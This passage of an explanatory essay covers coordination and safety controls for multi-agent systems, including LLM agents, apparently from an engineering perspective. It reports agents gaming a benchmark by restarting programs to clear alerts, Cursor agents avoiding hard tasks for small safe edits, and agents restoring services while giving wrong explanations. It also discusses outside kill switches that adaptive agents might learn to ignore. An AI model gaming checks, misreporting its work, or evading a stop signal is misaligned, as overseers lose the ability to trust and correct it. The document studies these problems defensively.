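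Another precaution is to give each agent a complete copy of the shared state and merge the copies afterwards. This suits source code better, but a merge tool that compares lines of text would miss a conflict between files, such as the one over the renamed function. Nobody can usefully copy a live cluster, run an agent on each copy and then merge the copies.

Serializability would rule out the canary result. *CoAgent* applies the guarantee to what each agent sees during the run as well as to the final state. Database theory provides a test for serializability. Two actions by different agents conflict if they touch the same item and at least one of them changes it. Each conflicting pair is represented by an arrow from the agent that acted first to the agent that acted second. If the arrows never form a loop, the run is equivalent to a serial one.

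In the canary case, A listed the deployments before B added one, which gives an arrow from A to B. B read geo's image before A changed it, which gives an arrow from B to A. That is a loop. The two craft that both read 10 units of fuel before either wrote produce the same loop. (The test is cautious. It rejects some runs that would have ended well, but it is much quicker than comparing a run with every possible serial order.)

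Serializability lets engineers reason about one agent at a time. If every agent keeps an invariant true when running alone, every serializable run also keeps it true. For the fuel depot, each craft's own check would then be enough to protect the reserve.

### Locks and retries

Two-phase locking is the older of the two standard ways to guarantee serializability. An agent takes a shared lock, which other readers can also hold, on anything it reads, and an exclusive lock on anything it changes. It keeps all its locks until it has finished, so no other agent can change what it has read while it is still working.

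Under optimistic control, each agent works without locks, assuming that no other agent will interfere, and keeps its changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anything the agent read has since changed. If nothing has, all its changes take effect together. Otherwise, the agent discards its work and starts again.

Both methods suit database transactions that last milliseconds, but LLM agents take minutes and start by reading widely, often searching a whole code repository or listing everything in a cluster. When the researchers tried locking on the canary case, both agents took shared locks on most of the cluster. B then could not add a deployment to a list that A had locked, and A could not change geo while B held a lock on it. After 16 seconds, they were deadlocked. A detector aborted B, which had to wait for A to finish and then redo everything.

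Optimistic control avoided the deadlock, but B had first examined the whole cluster, so each of A's three repairs invalidated something B had read. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only one value in it was wrong.

In a live system such as a Kubernetes cluster, commands take effect as soon as an agent issues them and cannot be held back in a private buffer, so an agent that has to abort may already have changed the system.

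### Telling the agent what changed

Unlike a database transaction, an LLM agent can look at a change, decide whether it matters to its plan, and redo only the affected part. CoAgent's protocol relies on this ability.

The simplest design, notifying every agent of every relevant change, can cause an endless series of updates. Suppose agent A must set x to half of y, agent B must set y to half of x, and both numbers start at 8. Each agent reads 8 and writes 4. These changes trigger new notifications, so both agents write 2, then 1, and so on.

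CoAgent prevents this by fixing an order among the agents at launch. They still run at the same time, but the result must match what they would have produced in that order. If A comes first, B hears about A's changes and A never hears about B's. A sets x to 4, B corrects y to 2, and they stop, exactly as if A had finished before B began. Three rules maintain the order:

1. An agent that reads an item sees changes by agents earlier in the order, and CoAgent hides changes by later ones.
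2. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent the new value. That agent decides what, if anything, to redo.
3. Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes an item after a later agent has done so, CoAgent undoes the later change where necessary, applies the earlier one, and then restores the later one in its proper place.

The third rule requires a tool to prepare an undo action before it makes each change. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, first saves its structure and all its rows. Emails and payments cannot be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

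In the canary case, A came first. When A repaired geo 15.7 seconds into the run, CoAgent notified B. B reread the image, saw that only the canary's image depended on it, and corrected the canary's image with one command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's change, and neither agent had stopped to wait.

*CoAgent* includes a proof sketch that this produces a serializable result if a notified agent correctly recognises and repairs what the change affects. Unlike a lock's guarantee, this one depends partly on a language model's judgement, and in 5 of 100 trials the model wrongly dismissed a notice as irrelevant. The protocol also assumes that every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and changes. An agent with free use of a command line could bypass the protocol.

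### Ten contended workloads

The researchers took five office tasks and five cluster-repair tasks from existing benchmarks. Those tasks never compete for the same items, so for each one the researchers wrote a second task that would conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, an inexpensive model.

| Method | Speed relative to serial, all ten pairs | Main cost | Time in the canary case |
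|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | No time saved | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | About 1.5 | Only 13 percent of trials pass | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per trial | 53.1 s |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 0.95 aborts per trial and 1.83 times the tokens | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | Correctness about 5 percent below serial and 1.15 times the tokens | 32.8 s |

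Uncoordinated agents had a pass rate of only 13 percent when they collided. The researchers chose every pair to produce a collision, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents would collide in ordinary use. Locking and optimistic control made the results much more reliable but saved almost no time, so a team that can wait might as well run its agents one after the other and avoid the complexity.

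CoAgent recovers most of the lost speed but occasionally produces a wrong result. The ten tests used only two agents at a time. In a team of fifty, one change by an early agent might force dozens of later ones to reconsider their plans, and each could misjudge the notice of that change.

The researchers also dealt with the command-line problem by adding a separate agent that may read the cluster but not change it. Whenever a working agent needs a tool, this agent builds one with declared effects and undo actions. Over 71 repair tasks it built 25 tools, and the working agent solved 63 of the tasks, while an agent with an unrestricted command line solved 45. The improvement probably had little to do with races. A tool that lists service ports, for example, can prompt an agent to check them. Still, the result shows that the restrictions need not make an agent less capable.

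### Reads that leave no record

Checking for stale reads requires a record of what each agent has read. The system in *S-Bus* builds this record from web traffic, so agents do not have to declare what they read. It logs every item an agent fetches, along with its version number, and rejects the agent's work if any of those items has since changed.

In its main example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read a description of the database, and then a third switches the project to a different kind of database. Without the check, the two would write a migration script and tests for the wrong database, and no error would appear. With the check, the system rejects both, and the agents reread the description. In a planning experiment, 590 of 639 commits were based on outdated information with the check off, and none of 638 were with it on.

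That result covers only the reads the system can see. On the paper's main workload, 26.1 percent of the items an agent relied on in a given step appeared in that step's traffic, because a model can also use earlier reads that are still in its context. Keeping the log for a whole session helps, but *S-Bus* estimates that the log still captures less than 70 percent of the reads that influenced the agents.

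*S-Bus* also gives evidence that preventing races does not always improve the work. When each agent had its own section to write, the results were coherent in every trial, even when the agents had stale information. When all the agents wrote one shared text, contradictions appeared in 100 percent of the texts protected by the check and 85.6 percent of the unprotected ones, where lost updates had deleted some of the contradictory passages. A language model was the only judge of coherence, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, serializability guarantees only that the agents could have produced the same text by working one at a time, and agents working that way can also contradict each other.

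### Five philosophers and five forks

Locks can also cause deadlock, as happened in flight when two of the Remote Agent's tasks each waited for a signal from the other. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests how easily LLM agents deadlock, using a problem that Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left forks at once, nobody can pick up a right one.

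Each agent could see only its own two forks, and on each turn it could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. If two agents reached for the same fork, the one with the lower number got it. An agent that held both forks ate, and the program then put its forks back. An episode lasted at most 30 turns. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in deadlock, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

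| Agent | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 (11.2 to 46.9) | 0 (0 to 16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 (34.2 to 74.2) | 60.0 (38.7 to 78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 (48.1 to 85.5) | 25.0 (11.2 to 46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 (59.1 to 88.2) | 0 (0 to 11.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 (74.4 to 96.5) | 0 (0 to 11.4) |
| Random choices | 13.3 (5.3 to 29.7) | 0 (0 to 11.4) |

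When all the agents acted at once, random choice had the lowest rate, though its interval overlaps GPT-5.2's. The intervals are too wide to rank most of the models. Five copies of one model in the same position tend to make the same decision, which produces the deadlock, whereas random agents rarely all reach in the same direction. Claude's high rate when the agents took turns had a different cause. It chose to wait in about 36 percent of its actions, and many episodes ran out of time.

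Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, and changed the rules it operated under. One round of messages before each action made little difference, with 86.7 percent of episodes still in deadlock (70.3 to 94.7). It let the agents announce their intentions but left no time to revise them. Three rounds cut deadlock to 0 percent (0 to 16.1) but needed four to five times as many calls to the model. Five rounds gave 5.0 percent (0.9 to 23.6).

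A single paragraph of instructions did equally well with no extra overhead. It told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones to take the left. A full deadlock requires everyone to hold the fork on the same side, which cannot happen if they all follow this rule. No episode ended in deadlock, and the group ate more often than under any other instruction tested. Telling the agents to wait a random turn or two also removed the deadlocks, but they ate far less.

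Doubling the number of philosophers to ten cut Gemini's rate from 90 to 10 percent (3.5 to 25.6) and Llama's from 76.7 to 16.7 percent (7.3 to 33.6). This should not reassure anyone who plans to add agents to a real system, because each new philosopher brings another fork. Competition for each fork therefore stays the same, whereas new agents on a software project usually compete for the same files.

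The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as every fork is held and no agent has two, although an agent could still put its fork down. It is therefore a better measure of how often agents get into a standoff than of whether they could get out of one. Newer models have replaced all five that it tested, so the individual rates are mainly of historical interest. The effect of the rules may last longer, and tests on newer models at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, are consistent with this.

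### Twenty agents doing the work of two or three

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) described Cursor's attempts to have hundreds of agents work on one program. In the first design, all the agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and a lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

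The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, some changed the file without taking the lock, and others failed while holding it. Even when the lock worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help.

One paragraph of instructions was enough for the dining philosophers, but their program refused to give one fork to two agents and put the forks back after each meal. Cursor's agents had to remember to respect locks and release them during long, complicated work. An LLM agent can apparently follow a simple ordering rule quite well, but ordinary software should enforce the lock and release it.

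Cursor then tried optimistic control, rejecting an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was simpler and more robust, and it limited collisions, but it gave the agents no reason to do the important work. They began to avoid difficult tasks and made small, safe edits instead. No agent took responsibility for the hard parts, and work continued without progress.

The design that succeeded gave agents different roles. Planners divided up the goal and could appoint subplanners for parts of it. Workers did not communicate with each other. Each took one task, completed it in its own copy of the code, and sent a report back to the planner. With this design, the agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. According to Fortune (2026), Cursor claimed this was one of the first times an AI system had worked on such an open-ended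 project for a week without human guidance.

In July 2026, Cursor used newer models to compare an improved version of its agent system with the old one. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that both versions had to build the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. With Grok 4.5, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts before the researchers paused it less than two hours in, while the new one produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents handled a single file, which accumulated 7,771 conflicts.

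Some of the improvements are forms of access control. When two workers' changes conflict, a neutral agent merges them, because the workers tended to overwrite the other's change or abandon their own. If a file grows too large, the system blocks new changes to it until another agent has split it. Planners must also make sure that no two parts of the team decide the same question. In the old run, planners unaware of each other had built three separate SQL packages, a failure that separate write areas could not have prevented.

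Both runs used the same model, so the comparison is good evidence that the system around a model can matter a great deal. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from access control, because Cursor also added reviewers and shared notes, among other changes. The count of merge conflicts also excludes stale reads that went undetected, because a merge conflict is a collision that the software has caught.

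Cursor never aimed for serializability. When Lin's team required every change to be fully correct before it entered the shared code, one small mistake could halt the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The team instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested a separate clean-up before any release. That is a reasonable choice for source code, where a compiler reports many of the errors and a later change can repair them. It would be a poor choice for the canary, which raised no alarm, or for the fuel depot, where no correction can recover fuel a craft has already burned.

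## The case for letting agents repair themselves

Model checking and access control will not stop every fault, so some will appear in agents that are already running. The case for letting agents repair these faults themselves is that nobody can foresee them all, and people may be too slow or too far away to help.

### IBM's control loop

In 2001, *Autonomic Computing*, a manifesto by IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, argued for letting business computers repair themselves. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, and Horn cited estimates that connecting a billion people and millions of businesses would take over 200 million IT workers. IBM hoped to sell the alternative, so this forecast deserves some suspicion. But Horn also argued that connected systems would soon need decisions faster than any human could make them, a problem that hiring more people would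 not solve.

Horn took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. He warned that automating each part separately would not be enough, because a faster heartbeat without a matching change in breathing would be disastrous. Groups of agents have the same problem, because a repair that helps one agent can disrupt the others.

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, turned the idea into a design. They expected designers to become less and less able to anticipate how components would interact, so the components would have to deal with their interactions while running. In their design, a program called an autonomic manager looks after each server, database or other component, and repeats four steps:

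1. It monitors the component and its surroundings.
2. It analyses the readings to find out what is wrong.
3. It plans a response.
4. It executes the plan, and further monitoring shows whether the plan worked.

Kephart and Chess describe an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output from three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the logs and a record of module dependencies to find which of the three caused the fault. It sends a report to a human developer, who corrects the code.

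The loop ends the harm quickly but leaves the hard part to a person. Elsewhere, Kephart and Chess describe a system that installs a known patch, or alerts a programmer if none exists. They also define self-healing as the repair of "localized" problems, which does not obviously include thirteen healthy workers overloading a messenger.

They expected people to hand over control in stages. Automated systems would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and only later act on their own decisions.

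### Forty minutes from help

NASA's researchers adopted IBM's idea for missions where help from Earth would arrive late. A craft in the asteroid belt that met a new problem would wait 40 minutes or more for guidance. Sterritt and Hinchey considered this delay unacceptable in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*. In *Autonomous and Autonomic Systems*, Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues add that something may block the signal for long periods, and that human controllers are expensive. They also note that a craft can pursue its goals independently and still be unable to look after itself.

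Their Agent Concept Testbed (ACT), a prototype for controlling a group of satellites, shows how the loop handles a draining battery. A sensor reports a low voltage, and the agent updates its model of the satellite. A reasoning component sets the goal of a full charge, and a planner lists the actions needed. The reasoning component checks the list, and another component carries out the actions one at a time. Even after the last action, the agent treats the problem as solved only once the voltage has risen. The voltage is measured at the battery, so this check doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own plan.

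LOGOS, the ground control prototype, faced less familiar faults than the run-down batteries that ACT's designers expected. Its fault agent worked from a store of known problems and fixes, and whenever a human analyst had to step in, it added the analyst's solution to the store. This is a practical way to reduce calls for help. But LOGOS could repair a fault alone only if somebody had already seen it, and the argument for self-repair relies heavily on agents fixing faults that nobody has seen before.

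An agent can sometimes contain a fault before anyone understands it. Sterritt and Hinchey (2005), in *From Here to Autonomicity*, compare this to a reflex, which moves a hand away from a hot object long before the burn heals. They describe a particle physics computing system that had to run without interruption because it might otherwise miss a rare event. When part of it fails, the system immediately overwrites less important programs to keep the essential monitoring running, and works out a better arrangement afterwards. They also propose that each autonomic manager regularly signal its health to its neighbours, so that one of them can restart it if it fails.

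The delay matters most for faults that get worse within 40 minutes, unlike the deadlock on Deep Space 1, which controllers could safely leave for nine hours. Self-management also had a drawback. Sterritt and Hinchey report that Deep Space 1 assessed its own health so it could send less data home, and operators lost their feel for how the craft normally behaved. Engineers then had it send summaries of its sensor data. Without something similar, the people who take over when self-repair fails may know too little about the craft to help.

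### A ring that recovers from any state

Kephart and Chess acknowledge that agents which keep adapting to one another may never settle into a stable state. But Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, had already shown that a group of agents following fixed rules could recover from any state, even if each agent could see only its neighbours. In the earlier designs he knew, a group that entered a bad state usually stayed there forever.

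A self-stabilising system reaches correct behaviour from any starting state and then keeps to it, provided its program is intact and faults cease. The blog post *Dijkstra's stabilizing token ring algorithm* (2015) explains that designers don't have to list the possible faults and prepare for each one, because they assume that the faults have left the system in the worst state possible. This answers the worry that nobody can foresee every fault, at least for faults that corrupt the system's data.

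Dijkstra's simplest example is a ring of machines numbered from 0 to *N*. Each holds a whole number from 0 to *K* − 1, where *K* is greater than *N*, and can read the number held by the machine on its left. (Machine 0's left-hand neighbour is machine *N*, which closes the ring.) At any moment, some machines have what Dijkstra calls a privilege, which could represent permission to use the shared fuel depot. The ring is in a correct state when exactly one machine has a privilege. There are two rules:

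- Machine 0 has a privilege when its number equals its neighbour's. When it moves, it adds 1 to its number, going back to 0 after *K* − 1.
- Every other machine has a privilege when its number differs from its neighbour's. When it moves, it copies its neighbour's number.

An imaginary scheduler picks one privileged machine at a time to move, and the ring must recover no matter which machines it picks. For example, a fault might leave three machines, each able to hold 0, 1 or 2, with the values 1, 0 and 1.

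| Move | Numbers in machines 0, 1 and 2 | Machines with a privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted start | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Machine 1 copies 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 and returns to 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 1 |

After two moves, only one privilege is left, and from then on it travels around the ring. The three machines have 27 possible states, 12 of which have more than one privilege. Each of those 12 reaches a single privilege within two moves, whichever machines the scheduler picks.

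The ring has two properties that every self-stabilising system needs. Closure means that any permitted move from a correct state leads to another correct state. Convergence means that the system reaches a correct state from any starting state after a finite number of moves.

Larger rings converge because only machine 0 can introduce a new number. The other *N* machines hold at most *N* different numbers, and more than *N* are available, so at least one number is missing from all of them. Machine 0 keeps counting and eventually reaches a missing number. It then cannot move again until machine *N* has the same number, which can happen only after every machine in between has copied it. All the machines then hold the same number, and only machine 0 has a privilege. Hoepman later proved in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* that *K* can equal *N* in any ring of three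 or more machines, so the ring in the table would also have converged with only 0 and 1.

Dijkstra found that the machines could not all be identical. If every machine followed the copying rule, they would all stop permanently as soon as their numbers matched. The language models in the dining philosophers test also stopped deadlocking when odd- and even-numbered agents had different instructions.

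The ring was useful outside theory too. Dijkstra had heard that engineers were using it within weeks to coordinate two computers that shared resources.

### What the guarantee assumes

Dijkstra's ring can recover from a fault that scrambles its numbers only if the fault leaves its rules intact. Damaged rules could be restored by fetching a clean copy from another craft, provided the code that fetches it still works. An LLM agent has no fixed rules to restore, so the theorem can apply to it only if ordinary software outside the model enforces the rules.

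Faults must also stop long enough for the system to recover. The three-machine ring needs at most two moves to recover, but a fresh fault after every move could keep it in a bad state indefinitely. Dijkstra also assumes that a machine reads its neighbour and changes its own number in one step, with no other machine acting in between. A real system would need some form of access control to provide this.

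The designers must define the correct states and write rules that satisfy closure. This is easy for a ring with one privilege, but the overloaded messenger does not satisfy closure. It starts with no backlog, which is a correct state, and thirteen workers following their programs take it out of that state. Clearing the backlog would therefore help only briefly. A rule that makes workers send less when the messenger falls behind could fix this, but somebody would have to foresee the overload to write it. With self-stabilisation, designers don't need to foresee how data might become corrupted, but they still have to foresee harm that the rules themselves produce.

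Finally, every machine must follow the rules. Suppose the ring is in the same corrupted state as before, 1, 0, 1, and machine 1 freezes at 0. Machine 0 adds 1, giving 2, 0, 1. Machine 2 copies machine 1, giving 2, 0, 0. Machine 0 must now wait until machine 2 holds a 2, but machine 2 only copies machine 1, which is frozen at 0. The ring has stopped permanently, even though it has exactly one privilege and therefore counts as correct.

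A machine that acts out of turn can do the opposite and keep creating extra privileges. Suppose all three machines hold 2, and machine 1 changes its number to 1 when it has no privilege. All three machines now have one. If they then follow the rules, the ring can recover as follows:

2, 1, 2 → 0, 1, 2 → 0, 1, 1 → 0, 0, 1 → 0, 0, 0

Machine 1 can then change its number to 2 out of turn, and all three have a privilege again. This can continue forever, even though machines 0 and 2 never make a mistake. They have no rule for excluding machine 1. If something outside the ring removed machine 1 and connected machine 2 directly to machine 0, the remaining two would recover by themselves.

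### Harm before recovery

The theorem guarantees recovery after a finite number of moves, but it does not limit the damage done in the meantime. In the corrupted state 1, 0, 1, all three machines have permission to use the fuel depot, and each could burn 6 units before the extra privileges disappeared. Self-stabilisation therefore suits systems that can tolerate temporary errors much better than systems with an invariant that must never fail.

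A machine cannot detect when the ring has recovered, so it cannot wait until then to touch the fuel. In the state 2, 0, 1, machine 2 holds 1 and reads 0 on its left, so it has a privilege, and so does machine 1. In the state 0, 0, 1, machine 2 holds and reads the same numbers but is the only machine with a privilege. It would need information from beyond its neighbour to distinguish these two states.

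### LLM agents that repair live systems

Unlike LOGOS or Dijkstra's ring, LLM agents can try to investigate an unfamiliar fault and invent a repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of this. It contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters running applications such as a hotel booking service and a social network. The faults included wrong network settings, buggy code, disk errors and several failures at once. Agents could read performance measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and could run commands that changed the cluster.

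Each agent first submitted a diagnosis and then repaired what it could within a 30-minute limit. A language model graded the diagnosis, and ordinary software checked whether the repair had removed the fault and left the system healthy. The researchers ran every problem three times in a quiet cluster and three times with noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that cleared up by themselves. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

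| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noisy | Diagnosed and repaired, quiet | Diagnosed and repaired, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

Three of the four combinations repaired most of the failures. Average repair times ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. Stronger models have appeared since, so today's agents would probably do better.

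The agents often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. In the quiet cluster, Stratus with Sonnet repaired 89 percent of the failures it had diagnosed correctly and 62 percent of those it had diagnosed incorrectly. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high repair rate to a mechanism that undoes a failed repair and tries another. Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Nobody told the agent that its diagnosis was wrong, but it could detect that the service was still failing.

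This feedback came from the cluster, as ACT's came from the battery. The agents typically ran between 19 and 28 commands to read the system's state before making their first change. Evidence from real services also suggests that such information matters. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites production comparisons in which much of an agent's advantage came from gathering more evidence rather than reasoning better about the same evidence.

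The results are less clear for unusual faults, which matter most to the case for self-repair. Thirteen of the problems involved faults or combinations of faults that earlier benchmarks lacked. In the quiet cluster, Stratus with Sonnet repaired 83 percent of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 59 percent of these new ones. Codex fell from 67 to 41 percent, while Claude Code rose from 72 to 74 percent. All three got both the diagnosis and the repair right much less often, with success rates between 15 and 28 percent. When a disk produced intermittent read errors, for example, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run and never proposed checking the disk. These percentages are rough because there were only 13 new problems, but they suggest that an agent can restore a service while giving people the wrong explanation for the failure.

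Clark and colleagues took some care to ensure that a repair fixed the underlying defect. They report that an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

SREGym tests something close to IBM's autonomic manager, an agent that looks after other components. Each agent started with a system that was already broken by a failure the agent had not caused. The ANTS worker's task would have been harder, because it would first have needed to notice that its own normal behaviour was causing the damage.

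Few LLM systems have been allowed to make repairs outside a test. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that help run online services. Fourteen only give advice and six can investigate but not change anything, so most are still at the early stages that Kephart and Chess described in 2003. Only two can change the service. One of them, Nissist, follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the actions its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. The evidence for Nissist comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents.

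The other is Stratus, which keeps the agents that investigate separate from the one that makes repairs. Its designers guarantee that a failed repair will not leave the service worse off, provided that no other agent changes the system at the same time, every undo action works, and the risk of each action is limited. CoAgent's corrections also rely on undo actions, so in both systems self-repair depends partly on access control. *AOI* (2026), another cloud system that separates reading from writing, reports a 24.4 percent gain in success when it counts the best of five attempts. A live service would still need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

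Zhao and colleagues found no controlled evidence that Nissist or Stratus improves results in production. The only such evidence in their survey is for Narya, which does not use a language model. It predicts failures and chooses from a narrow range of preventive actions, and its operators measured the results over fifteen months. Zhao and colleagues think the evidence is strong because Narya's options are so limited.

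There is even less evidence for teams of LLM agents coping with faults among their own members. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that support for reliability methods in such applications comes mainly from software repositories and test systems, with only one study from production. It describes the ResMAS project, which found that how well a team withstands an agent's failure depends on which agents communicate with each other and on their instructions. ResMAS generated sturdier communication networks and instructions to match, so the gain in resilience came from redesigning the team rather than from agents repairing one another.

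## The case for stopping agents from outside

Even the best repair agent in the SREGym tests left about a fifth of the failures unrepaired, and an agent that finds nothing wrong with itself will not attempt a repair. Sterritt and Hinchey want designers to look for race conditions and harmful emergent behaviour beforehand, and agents to try to heal themselves. If both fail, they propose that the agent self-destruct as a last resort, to prevent further damage.

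In *Biologically-Inspired Concepts for Autonomic Self-Protection in Multiagent Systems*, Sterritt and Hinchey expect to need a way to stop agents from outside because nobody can foresee every condition. Further work showed that most of the frequencies in the FAST project's models would be little more than guesses, and a swarm that learned would keep changing them. They argue that such systems therefore need more built-in safeguards.

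In *Apoptotic Robotics*, Sterritt argues that the final safeguard should be outside the agent's control. A robot's sensors may be unable to detect the problem, or its learned behaviour may keep it from recognising that it is at fault. An outside stop can also be used before anyone has diagnosed the problem. An engineer who can't explain why a service is failing can still switch off the agent that seems responsible and investigate afterwards.

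### Cells that die by default

The proposal copies apoptosis, the programmed death of cells. A cut can push skin cells into the muscle below, where they may grow into a tumour if they survive and divide. But cells carry a program for their own destruction, which runs unless they constantly receive chemical "stay alive" signals. LibreTexts' *Active (altruistic) cell death* gives the shedding of autumn leaves as another example of programmed death.

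In this orderly process, the cell shrinks, breaks down its own proteins and splits into small wrapped fragments, which other cells absorb. A cell that dies from injury instead leaks toxic substances and causes inflammation. The software equivalent of an orderly death would be an agent that releases its locks before it stops, unlike the Cursor agents that failed while still holding theirs.

A dividing cell also receives a signal to self-destruct, and it dies unless a separate signal overrides that one. Sterritt and Hinchey compare this to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile. Division is the most dangerous moment for the body because a single cell that keeps dividing can become a tumour. Engineers could similarly require an agent to get fresh permission before its riskiest actions.

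The analogy works best when individual agents are expendable. A body can lose a skin cell with almost no harm, and ANTS could have done without one worker in a thousand. In *Achieving Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Autonomic and Apoptotic Computing*, Sterritt (2020) accepts that designers would rarely want a self-destruct mechanism for a whole system, and recommends it mainly for components.

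### Four signals

Sterritt and Hinchey combine the stay-alive signal with three others. Two of the four carry information from an agent to its supervisor or neighbours, and the other two control what the agent may do.

| Signal | Direction | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | From the agent | I am running | If it stops, another agent can try a restart |
| Pulse | From the agent | This is how healthy I am | If it changes, others can prepare for trouble |
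| Stay-alive | To the agent | You may continue | If it stops, the agent ends itself |
| Quiescence | To the agent, or set by the agent itself | Sleep until the concern is resolved | The agent later wakes or ends itself |

The agent can send the pulse as two beats, one to report its own condition and the other to report the condition of its surroundings. Sterritt and Hinchey want the pulse to carry very little data, so that whoever receives it can react at once without analysing a long message.

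The overloaded messenger shows why the signals need to be separate. Suppose the messenger can serve twelve workers and a thirteenth joins. The new worker's heartbeat continues because its program is running, and its pulse reports good health because nothing in it is broken. But the messenger's pulse reports a growing backlog, so the ruler puts the thirteenth worker to sleep. The other twelve send slightly less than the messenger can relay, so the backlog shrinks. If another messenger has room, the ruler can wake the worker and assign it there. If none ever does, the ruler can stop sending the worker the stay-alive signal.

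Rulers would have used the stay-alive signal for ordinary retirement too. Sterritt and Hinchey expected the craft's batteries to lose capacity after several months of recharging. A ruler would then withdraw the signal, and the swarm would need a replacement from the factory ship or from Earth. The ruler would do the same for a worker that had hit an asteroid.

### Three missed signals

A supervisor could instead stop an agent by sending it a kill command. Sterritt calls this weak apoptotic computing. In the strong kind, death is the default, and an agent dies when it stops receiving a signal to stay alive. He prefers the strong kind because a kill command may never reach an agent in a hostile environment, such as an agent carrying password updates, and because a robot that adapts may learn to ignore the command.

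Death by default has a cost that a kill command avoids, which is that healthy agents die when their signals go astray. Suppose 1,000 craft should each receive a signal every minute, 1 percent of signals fail to arrive, and three misses in a row end a craft. If each loss is independent of the others, the chance that three particular signals in a row all fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one in a million. But a day has 1,440 minutes, so the swarm has 1.44 million opportunities a day for such a run of misses, and it loses about 1.4 healthy craft daily. (The exact figure is 1.43, because a run of four misses contains two runs of three but can end a craft only once.)

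Each additional miss the rule requires reduces losses about a hundredfold and delays the response by a minute. The table shows the effect over ten years, the mission length the ANTS engineers wanted, if nobody replaces the lost craft.

| Misses in a row that end a craft | Healthy craft lost per day at first | Healthy craft lost in ten years | Longest wait after the ruler stops signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
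| 3 | 1.4 | 995 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 0.014 | 51 | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 0.00014 | 0.5 on average | 5 minutes |

The three-miss rule would destroy half the swarm in about 16 months, and over the whole mission it would do more damage than the planners expected from the asteroid belt. Requiring four misses would make false deaths a minor problem. The extra minute spent waiting for the fourth miss would rarely matter to a craft on a solar sail, but an LLM agent can issue many commands in that time.

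Death by default has an advantage over a kill command only when contact stays lost or the agent would disregard the command. Occasional lost messages are not a good reason to prefer it, because a ruler can repeat the command. If the ruler sends it every minute over this link, the first attempt succeeds 99 percent of the time, and the first three all fail only one time in a million.

When contact stays lost, the choice depends on which mistake does more damage. Suppose that one in every thousand craft that lose contact is harmful. Death by default destroys 999 healthy craft for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth using only if a harmful craft left running would do more damage than losing the 999 healthy ones. In ANTS, the harmful craft would have to be able to ruin nearly the whole swarm.

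A robot that could learn to ignore a kill command, as Sterritt suggests, might also learn to ignore a missing stay-alive signal if its own adaptable software counts the misses. The counter must therefore be somewhere that the robot's learning cannot alter. Similarly, a separate program could cut NASA's Remote Agent off from the spacecraft.

### When the ruler goes silent

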